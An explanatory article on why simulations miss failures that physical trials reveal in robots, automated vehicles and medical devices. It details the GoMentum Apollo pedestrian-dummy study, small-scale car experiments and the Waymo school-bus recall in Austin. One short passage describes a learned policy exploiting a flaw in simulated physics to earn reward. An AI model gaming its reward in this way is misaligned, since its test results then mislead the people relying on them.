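# Failures of robots, vehicles and medical devices that physical trials find and simulations miss

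## How robots, vehicles and medical devices are tested before release

Robot arms, driverless cars and automatic insulin pumps all run software that reads sensors and then acts on the physical world, where a mistake can break goods or injure people. Their makers do most of the testing before release on computers. Engineers run the system in a simulator, which is software that imitates the physical world, or score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of recorded cases with known answers. Physical trials come later and in far smaller numbers. Some systems pass the software tests and then fail in the physical world. Engineers call the difference between a system's simulated and physical behavior the sim-to-real gap.

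Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that every simulator is imperfect because it replaces the world with equations and approximations. They add that a robot can still work well if its policy (the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements) tolerates the differences between the simulator and the real world. For a tester, then, an inaccurate simulator is a problem mainly when it gives a robot the wrong test result.

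### The sequence of tests

Engineers first test automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when something blocks its path, entirely in software. They write scenarios that fix where the car starts, what other road users do and what the surroundings look like. Building the scenes takes work and running them takes computing time, but the tester controls everything, so the same pedestrian can step off the same kerb a thousand times, or a little faster each time. More realistic simulations run more slowly. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a detailed and a simple simulation of such a braking test. The detailed version simulates the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the physics of solid bodies. The simple version gives the braking function the true position of every object and moves the car using a short geometric model. It ran 1.8 times faster, and a simple version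 of a test for another driving system, FrenetiX, ran 4 times faster, but the simplification can change whether a scenario comes out as safe or unsafe. Some teams build a digital twin, a simulator that copies a particular real place or machine, such as a single road junction.

Next, engineers connect real hardware to the simulator. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles define two versions of this. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the final hardware of one part of the vehicle runs the final software and exchanges signals with a simulated environment. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete real car drives on a test bed or a track and responds to virtual surroundings, for example by braking for a simulated pedestrian. The tester still controls the traffic but no longer has to rely on a model of the car. Both methods require real parts, and testing whole vehicles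 also requires room to drive them. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up that uses scaled-down cars to save space and money.

Then the real system goes to a controlled test site, such as a track, a laboratory, a staged car park, a home full of measuring instruments or a trial clinic. In track tests under European Union rules, for example, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, sometimes near a ball or a shopping bag, and a cyclist dummy crosses at 15 km/h. The car must avoid both, but must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. Testers control who is on the track and what they do, but not the weather or the light, which is why *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists environmental conditions among the things that proving grounds cannot replicate.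 A full-size test also needs a vehicle, a site and a crew for every run, which *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a review of test set-ups for automated vehicles, describes as impractical for early or frequent testing.

After the test site comes a supervised field trial, in which the system works among the public while a person, such as a safety driver or a nurse, stands ready to take over. The developer controls little beyond the place, the hours and the power to intervene, and must pay a supervisor for every hour of operation. Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret, because when the safety driver brakes, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. *Physical AI*, a book-length survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), raises this problem. After the trial, the developer releases the system for field use, meaning operation among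 the ordinary public outside any test site.

Other machines go through much the same sequence. For robots and automated laboratories, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends starting with recorded or simulated data, then using real hardware with inert materials, then running limited procedures supervised by an expert who has set the stopping conditions in advance. It recommends introducing deliberate faults next, such as conflicting readings from two sensors, and only then letting the machine run unattended. Developers of medical devices start with bench tests, computer models of patients, or stored scans and records. They then run a small study under close medical supervision, followed by a larger trial in clinics or homes, and they keep collecting reports of harm after release.

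In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles are safe through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring them afterwards (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). Under European Union rules, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

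### Comparing a simulated result with a physical one

The cleanest way to check a simulator is a paired trial, in which engineers run the same system on the same test case in simulation and physically, and compare the outcomes. Suppose a team runs 100 paired trials and gets these invented results:

| | Passes physically | Fails physically |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 70 | 10 (missed failures) |
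| **Fails in simulation** | 5 (false alarms) | 15 |

A missed failure is a physical failure in a case the simulation passed, and a false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur physically. The system failed 25 cases physically and the simulation passed 10 of them, so the missed-failure rate is 10/25, or 40%. The simulation passed 80 cases in total, so 10/80, or 12.5%, of its passes were wrong, which indicates how far to trust a simulated pass. Both percentages describe the same 10 cases, so a reader has to know which one a study reports.

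The system passed 80% of cases in simulation and 75% in physical trials. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and in the real world, which here is five points. The simulator gave the wrong verdict on 15 cases out of 100, but the gap is smaller because false alarms partly cancel missed failures in the averages.

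Missed failures are also easy to overlook because they come to light only when someone physically runs cases that the simulation passed. A team short of track time will be tempted to test only the 20 simulated failures on the track. It will confirm 15 of them, find that the other 5 were false alarms, and learn nothing about the ten missed failures, which matter most. Even a team that reran ten of the 80 simulated passes, chosen at random, would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding no missed failures.

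Robotics teams mostly report a success rate: the number of successful rollouts divided by the number of all rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some ways of failing are much more serious than others. Success rates in simulation often come out too high, and they can still be useful, as four imaginary systems show:

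| System | Success rate in simulation | Success rate physically |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 20% |

Every simulated score is at least 30 points too high, but the systems are in the right order. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests' rankings match, on a scale from −1 to 1. The common version, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. Here every *d* is zero, so the result is 1. If B and C had swapped places in the physical trials, each would have *d* = 1 (ignoring the sign), and the result would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1.

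A developer choosing one of the four systems for further work can rely on this simulator, but a regulator who requires 80% success cannot, because A and B pass in simulation and fall far short in physical trials. Pearson correlation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe as a measure of how well a simulator predicts physical performance, has the same weakness. It is calculated from the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line. For these four systems it is 0.98, and taking 30 points off every simulated score would not change it.

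### Four reasons why a simulation misses a failure

A system can pass in simulation and fail in a physical trial because the simulator models the cause of the failure wrongly or leaves it out, because the system exploits an error in the simulator, or because the two tests differ in scoring or timing. A failure can have several of these causes, but it helps to distinguish them because they need different fixes.

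A cause is *modelled wrongly* when the simulator contains it but with the wrong physics or the wrong numbers. Contact is the standard example. Real materials deform under pressure and friction varies with speed, but simulators often reduce a touch to a few points and friction to a simple formula so that they run fast. A policy trained on these simplifications may let a real object slip. Sensors can be modelled wrongly too. Many simulators add random noise of constant size to a depth camera's readings, while a real depth camera's errors grow with distance and its readings have gaps at the edges of objects. Engineers can often correct wrong numbers by calibration, which means recording the real system and adjusting the simulator until it reproduces the recording.

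A cause is *left out* when the simulator has no representation of it. Aljalbout and colleagues find that simulators rarely include worn parts, hot motors, batteries whose voltage drops under load or lost network messages. Most human behavior is also left out, since a simulated person usually follows a preset path with a few basic reactions, and so is any situation for which nobody wrote a scenario. Calibration does not help because there is no number to adjust. *Physical AI* gives a hypothetical example in which robots open drawers in office kitchens, and at one site the drawer keeps stalling although the approach and grasp look correct. Engineers rebuild the kitchen in simulation, where the same approach opens the drawer, so the fault must lie in the simulated drawer. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper then reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks.

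An *exploited error* can arise when a policy learns inside the simulator. Training by trial and error reinforces whatever earns a reward, including movements that succeed only because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Simulated fingers might sink slightly into a block and hold it with a force that no real finger could apply. The policy can come to depend on a flaw that would hardly matter for a controller written by hand. Testing in the same simulator will not reveal the problem, because the flaw is present there too, but testing in a second simulator with different flaws might.

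*Different scoring or timing* can make a simulated test result wrong even when the simulated motion is perfectly accurate. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Simulated scores can also depend on information unavailable outside the simulator, such as an exact record of every collision. A simulator can stop its clock while the policy computes the next movement, whereas in a physical trial a falling cup keeps falling during the computation. Control loops may also run at different speeds in the two settings, which is enough to make a stable robot unstable.

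To tell these causes apart, engineers replay a real robot's commands in the simulator and measure, moment by moment, how far the simulated state drifts from the recorded one. A large drift means the simulator models some of the physics incorrectly or omits it. If the motions match but the pass/fail results differ, the scoring is at fault. This method requires a full record of the robot's commands and movements, not just a list of passes and failures.

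### What physical tests miss

Physical tests are few and slow, which is a serious argument for simulation. *Physical AI* reports that developers of the humanoid robot model GR00T N1 produced 780,000 simulated rollouts in 11 hours. In a separate project, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 76,000 real ones, which the simulator could have matched in a little over an hour. Both teams were gathering training data, but physical tests also need a robot, an operator and tidying up between attempts. They may also have to be repeated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that if a manufacturer changes a car's sensors, the complete vehicle needs its full road trial again.

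Simulation has an even greater advantage over physical trials when events are rare. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million kilometres. A trial fleet of 50 cars that each drive 200 km a day will meet it about once in 100 days, in whatever weather there is that day, and the safety driver will probably intervene. In a simulator, an engineer can write the situation once and run thousands of variations, including ones that would be unethical to stage with real people. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method that draws test cases from a large database of human driving instead of relying on engineers to invent them, so the set includes both everyday situations and rare, safety-critical ones.

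A simulator is hardest to check in the conditions where testers need it most. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving a real test car near the limits of its grip risks expensive damage, and that the car's motion is also difficult to model there. Recordings of emergencies are scarce, and *Physical AI* points out that data used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate. In response, the European Union restricts what a simulator may be used for. Assessors examine the simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for the purpose, and their findings determine the conditions under which its results may support an approval.

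## A self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a full-size self-driving car by researchers from two University of California campuses, a regional branch of the American Automobile Association and the electronics company LG. They searched a simulator for situations in which the car would come too close to a pedestrian, then staged seven of the simulated situations, some dangerous and some harmless, on a test track.

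The car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The team used this version because their hardware supported nothing newer. It dates from January 2019, so the failures below do not describe current cars. The comparison is still worth studying in detail because the team published the outcome of every run.

### Building the crossing in simulation

The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, which has 19 miles of road and 48 intersections. The team drove around its small downtown area and recorded hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and position data. They turned the lidar points into a three-dimensional surface that included the bumps and cracks in the road, and covered it with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. They then added lane lines, crosswalks, signs and speed limits, and loaded this digital twin of the area into LG's driving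 simulator. Apollo used the same detailed maps in the simulator and on the track.

In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then carries on. The car and the pedestrian always start from the same places, and the pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Three numbers change from one test case to the next:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, between 7 and 15 seconds
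- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, between 4 and 7 metres
- the length of the hesitation, between 1 and 3 seconds

The software drew each number at random, with every value in the range equally likely.

A case counted as safe if the centre of the car stayed more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian throughout. The team also calculated a margin, the smallest distance reached minus 2.5 metres, so a run with a smallest distance of 2.23 metres has a margin of −0.27 and fails. Because the distance is measured from the middle of the car, the actual gap at the threshold depends on where the pedestrian is. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian 2.5 metres directly ahead of the centre is at most 40 centimetres from the bumper. The side of the car is only 0.95 metres from the centre, so a run can fail even when a pedestrian beside the car is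 more than a metre away from it.

The team simulated 1,294 cases, and about 2% of them broke the rule. Most of these involved a pedestrian who stopped after a short walk, but no simple formula separated safe cases from unsafe ones, and a few hand-picked tests would probably have missed the pattern. The team then chose two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three marginal ones (M1 to M3) and two safe ones (S1 and S2). The marginal cases passed in simulation, but some cases with slightly different delays and distances failed. The safe cases passed, and so did all the cases close to them.

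### Twenty-three runs on the track

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar, three cameras and a positioning system accurate to about 2 centimetres. The pedestrian was a jointed dummy on a low platform, which a motor and pulley dragged across the road. The team ran each case two to five times. The table shows the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, in metres.

| Case | In simulation | On the track, run by run | Unsafe track runs |
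|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe. In one, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. In another run, the car came as close as 1.58 metres to the dummy without hitting it, which is possible only if the dummy was to the side of the car. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe.

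The exception was the first run of M3. The simulated car had stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. At its closest to a collision, it would have hit the pedestrian in 0.75 seconds at its current speed, the shortest time in any of the 23 runs. In simulation, M3's minimum distance was the second largest of the seven cases, larger even than that of S1, one of the two "safe" cases. A tester who ranked cases by simulated distance alone would have given M3 low priority for track testing. Fremont and colleagues included it because neighbouring cases had failed.

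M3 passed on its other two runs, so a team that drove it only once would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the failure. The smallest distance to the pedestrian in M2 also varied, from 3.40 to 14.38 metres over five runs of the same test, and S1 once passed with only 29 centimetres to spare. In 17 of the 23 runs the real car kept further from the pedestrian than the simulated car did, so the simulator was not consistently too optimistic.

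The simulator was clearly useful for finding unsafe cases. It flagged about 26 of 1,294, and the two that the team tried on the track both produced real failures within a day. It is much harder to tell how far to trust a simulated pass. Of the 15 track runs that the simulator had passed, one was unsafe. There were six unsafe runs in all, so the simulator missed one failure in six. But the team deliberately spent a third of its track runs on the 2% of cases that failed in simulation, which makes missed failures look rarer than they would be in a random sample of the scenario.

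A rough calculation corrects for this. About 1,268 cases passed in simulation. If one in 15 of them were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures and caught about 16, the number of real failures among the 26 cases it flagged. It would then have missed more than four-fifths of the real failures in this scenario. The true share is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs were of marginal cases near the failures, and the five runs of safe cases were all safe. The experiment cannot determine that share, and track runs of a few dozen randomly chosen simulated passes would have helped more than extra runs of F1 and F2.

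### Why the car failed

The team replayed the recorded data in Apollo's visualization tool to see what the software was doing in each of the six unsafe runs. Apollo works in stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning decides what the car should do. The team described its diagnoses as hypotheses:

- In the collision, perception failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.
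- In the first run of F2, prediction wrongly concluded that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so that moving forward seemed safe.
- In the other four runs, including the near miss in M3, planning kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

The simulator ran the same planner code that caused the planning failures, and it had already shown that Apollo could behave badly around this pedestrian. But it incorrectly predicted which combinations of delay, distance and hesitation would trigger the bad behavior. When the planner was close to switching between decisions, a small difference in the position, speed or timing of its inputs could be enough to change its choice.

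Fremont and colleagues listed several possible sources of such differences. Errors in satellite positioning could place the car slightly off its starting point. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and the camera images were synthetic. Apollo ran on different computers in simulation and on the track, which affects its timing. On the track, a person started the dummy by hand. Most of these are things modelled wrongly or differences in timing, two of the reasons for missed failures given in the previous section.

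To find out how much of the gap came from the hand triggering, the team took the actual delays, distances and hesitation times from the track recordings of the four runs with accurate position logs, and simulated each run five times with those values. The new simulations still did not match the track, so triggering errors were not the whole cause. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also did not start driving from the real starting position in the simulator, so the team had to move the car a little.

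The researchers compared the real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest difference between two paths in both space and time. If two paths are identical except that they differ by 1 metre at one point, or that one runs a second late throughout, the distance is 1. The real and simulated paths differed by between 5 and 11. The five repeated simulations differed from one another by between 1.1 and 3.7, although nothing in the test had changed. LG's simulator always gives the same result for the same input, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the link between the two programs. It was largest in the simulations of the run that ended in the collision.

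The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce broadly similar runs, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. It also suggested treating a large spread between identical simulations as a warning sign about the driving software. That would have been an easy check on M3, which had originally passed on the basis of a single simulation. The team did not include the near miss in the four runs it simulated again, so nobody knows whether a more accurate slope, a denser lidar or a hundred repetitions would have revealed it.

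### How the track falls short of a street

A test track, like a simulation, only approximates a real street. The dummy could not see the car, step back or wave it on. It moved in a straight line at a fixed speed, on flat streets with fresh markings. The team had wanted the dummy to start walking when the car reached a set distance, so that every run would be the same, but the platform's maker confirmed that it could not do this. Instead, someone started a countdown when the car moved off and launched the dummy when the time ran out.

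The track tests covered only one of the two groups of unsafe cases that the simulator predicted. The team left out the other group, in which the pedestrian set off late, because those cases were harder to reproduce with the platform.

Track testing also took a lot of labor. Eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and calibrating the car and equipment, then another half-day on about 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is about two and a half person-hours per run. At the same pace, driving all 1,294 simulated cases once would take more than 50 days, and those cases cover only one pedestrian at one corner. Track tests also cover only situations that someone has thought to stage, a limit that matters again with the Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses.

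### Cheaper comparisons with small cars

Several research groups have avoided these costs by using model cars, which can drive hundreds of laps indoors. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a digital twin of both. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images alone. They trained one version of each network on laps in the simulator and another on laps on the real track, so the comparison is slightly looser than a strict paired trial. Both versions of all three networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

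The researchers then disturbed the camera images while the cars were driving, for example with blur, simulated fog or changes in brightness. They tried 19 kinds of disturbance at five strengths on each network, which made 285 pairs of laps, and scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The scores were the same in 58% of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. In all the tests they later used to plan physical trials, the simulated car completed 86 laps without error, but the real car failed in 25 of those cases, so about 29% of the simulated passes were wrong, compared with one in 15 at GoMentum. The disturbed images were deliberately unlike anything the networks had learned from, so this is a harsher test than a pedestrian crossing the road.

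The results were the opposite for adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a small, calculated pattern to the image to push the steering in one direction. In 36 pairs, the real car never did worse than the simulated one, and in 16 it did better. Stocco and colleagues suspect that noise in real images disrupts the pattern. The simulator therefore underestimated the effect of blurred images and overestimated the effect of attacks, so no single correction factor would fix its results.

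They also found a way to choose which simulated passes to test physically. They had each network process the same image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much its answers varied. Physically testing only the passes with above-median variation would have taken 42 runs instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. The method is promising for teams with little track time, although the researchers tried it on only one track with one type of car.

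Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found the cause of a failure that simulation had missed. Their small car had to avoid two obstacles, one on a bend. One of the two driving systems they tested worked in separate stages, like Apollo, and located obstacles with a depth sensor. It failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When the team bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. The fault therefore lay in perception, and it did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor readings were too clean.

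The other system was a single neural network that steered directly from camera images. For this network, the simulator both predicted failures that did not happen on the real car and missed failures that did. On the course with the difficult bend, the network failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. In an unfamiliar room with a different floor and background, it failed all three real runs but none of the three simulated ones. The simulated outcomes were wrong in both settings, even though the total number of failures was similar, with five in simulation and three on the real car.

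A better simulation caught these failures, but it needed the real car. In this method, called mixed reality, the car drove in the real room with its real sensors while software inserted virtual obstacles into the sensor data. As in the physical tests, the staged system failed four of eight runs, and the camera-based network passed on the bend and failed in the new room. Putting the real car into a fully simulated scene, as in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests described earlier, was less successful. It reproduced only two of the staged system's four failures and all five of the network's false alarms. For faults in perception, realistic sensor data mattered more than realistic driving. Mixed reality saves the cost of physical obstacles and makes collisions harmless, but it is still largely a physical trial that needs a car, a room and motion-tracking cameras.

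Using a second simulator is cheaper. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They propose searching for failures in several simulators and trusting only those that occur in all of them. This should reduce false alarms, but it does little for missed failures. A failure that shows up in only one simulator gets low priority, even though that simulator might be the most realistic. Testers worried about missed failures would do better to investigate every case that fails in any simulator.

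### Comparisons with current cars

Few researchers have repeated the GoMentum experiment with full-size cars. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) screened 4,195 publications and found 235 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 compare simulated and real results directly, and the other 103 only propose ways to reduce the gap. Many of the direct comparisons use camera images or lidar points, and only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions. Full-size vehicles appear in 76. Only six studies, including the GoMentum experiment, compare results directly, report safety outcomes and use full-size vehicles.

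The reviewers warn that a more realistic image or a more accurate model of the car's motion does not by itself make the simulator's pass-or-fail results more reliable, because the change may never affect how the car drives. They ask for public collections of paired trials that report the full table of passes and failures. Such collections are still needed in 2026, which suggests that the field knows little about its own simulators.

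The largest recent test of a current open-source system was run in simulation, so it does not fill this gap. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a driving system that many researchers use, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity track. They ran every case three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision, which is a sensible rule given M3. The system passed 6 of 14 basic driving skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 78.8% of tests in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The first version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), attributes this to the system failing to recognize that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intends to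 cross.

Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human drivers against real crash data from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. This shows that the traffic around the test car is realistic on average, but not that the simulated test car behaves like a real one. On the track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed tests of two of the skills, one of them involving a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware took a different test, in simulated traffic designed to provoke dangerous situations, and the researchers concluded that it should do more to avoid them. They wanted only to show that their method works on a track, and they did not report results for the same system on the same cases in simulation and on the track. It is therefore unknown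 whether Autoware would hit a real dummy away from a crosswalk as often as it hit the simulated one.

People who test these cars report the same problem. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 practitioners and researchers, lists the gap between simulation and real-world testing among seven unmet needs. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts and relied on the practitioners' accounts of their work, so the study is better evidence of what worries testers than of how common each problem is.

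The interviewees thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be useless for testing perception, which depends on light, shadows and reflections that are hard to simulate. The small-car experiments support this view, but the GoMentum experiment complicates it, since the one failure the simulator missed there was a planning failure. Planning depends on the output of perception and its timing, so a simulator may have to get both right to test planning when the car is close to failing.

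Interviewees also described critical failures that happen only occasionally and that engineers cannot reproduce under the same conditions. They knew of no general remedy and no agreed way to decide when a car is safe enough. One said that developers rarely publish comparable results, sensor set-ups or test procedures. Some companies may well have run their own version of the GoMentum experiment on current cars, but outsiders cannot check how often cars that passed in simulation also passed on the track.

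## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses in Austin

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Their problems with school buses were discovered on ordinary streets rather than on a test track. Waymo has told regulators a good deal about what its cars did around school buses, but its recall report included almost nothing about the tests beforehand.

American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off. The driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a hinged stop sign called a stop arm. In Texas, other drivers must stop and stay stopped while the signals are on, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they may stop, look and drive on.

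### The first reports and the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents. A Waymo spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the company had already made improvements and would add more in its next software release.

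Since May, Atlanta's schools had reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Austin found more, partly because it has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

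Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed on 10 December 2025. Its software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way.

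Waymo's own monitoring had picked up the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on. Engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company sent out a software correction between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall was the formal notice for the update the cars already had, although news reports often treat the two as separate attempts at a repair. Because the update was rolled out gradually, some of the five violations in the district's letter may have involved cars still running the old software.

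A simulator could in principle have caught this fault, because no difficult physics was involved. The scene needs a stopped bus, a waiting car and enough time for the software to decide to move. But engineers would have had to run the complete software, because the error came from new predictions feeding into an old feature. They would also have had to repeat the test for every release. A test that checked only for collisions would have missed the fault, because Waymo reported none in any of these events.

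Waymo told NHTSA that it released the update "following successful validation". It did not say whether it had validated the update in simulation, on replayed recordings or with real buses on a closed course, or how many cases its engineers tried. A week earlier, NHTSA had asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for every test and simulation connected with the problem, including the results. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo's tests left out the scene, modelled it wrongly or scored it wrongly.

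Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the fault described in the recall explains all of the incidents. The recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again too early, but Koopman points out that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The counts give his doubt some support. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. A few of those may have come after 14 November, but others may have had a different cause. Any Atlanta cases from before the August release would also need another explanation.

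### Four hours in a parking lot

In early December the Austin school district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, described the session in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and for four hours district staff did whatever Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

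The early-December date is for the offer, and Hafezizadeh did not give a date for the session. The district's count was 20 in early December and 24 in mid-January, so the two or three later violations probably happened between those dates, but they can't be identified exactly.

Waymo told an Austin television station that it was using the session to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data helps software recognize that a bus's signals are on. The recall addressed a different fault, in which the car responded to the bus but then drove on because of a wrong prediction. If Waymo needed recordings of flashing lights in December, its engineers probably suspected that the cars also had trouble seeing the signals, which would fit the videos of cars that never slowed down.

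The session may still have been useful despite the later violations. Engineers have to train the software on new recordings, check it and release it, so the cars that passed buses in the following weeks may not yet have had the updated version. But the session was too small to show that the cars were safe. For example, if Waymo's cars failed at one stopped bus in 200 and the two cars made 100 approaches in the parking lot (both figures are hypothetical), they would have had about a 60% chance of completing the session without a failure.

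A parking lot also lacks much of what surrounds a bus on a road, such as passing traffic and children who do not know they are in a test. Wendy Ju, a Cornell Tech researcher who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge (2026) that it is hard to know what to design for without some understanding of everything that might happen.

Koopman sees the extra data collection as a sign that Waymo was struggling. Koopman has long predicted that driving software which learns the whole task from examples would do well in ordinary traffic but be hard to correct in rare situations, and suspects, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that Waymo had moved towards such software. The recall report points to a narrower cause, a changed prediction method. Koopman's broader complaint is better supported, because most of the 100 million miles that Waymo cites as experience came from earlier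 versions of its software and could not have revealed a fault that first appeared in the 20 August release.

### The remote worker's answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles, has published a preliminary account of one Austin incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, two months after Waymo had finished its update.

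A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, separated from the bus by a turning lane and another westbound lane. The events followed in this order:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, between the bus and the Waymo car.
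3. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. The worker answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus illegally without crashing, and people were driving five of them. The Waymo car had done better than the human drivers until it received the wrong answer.

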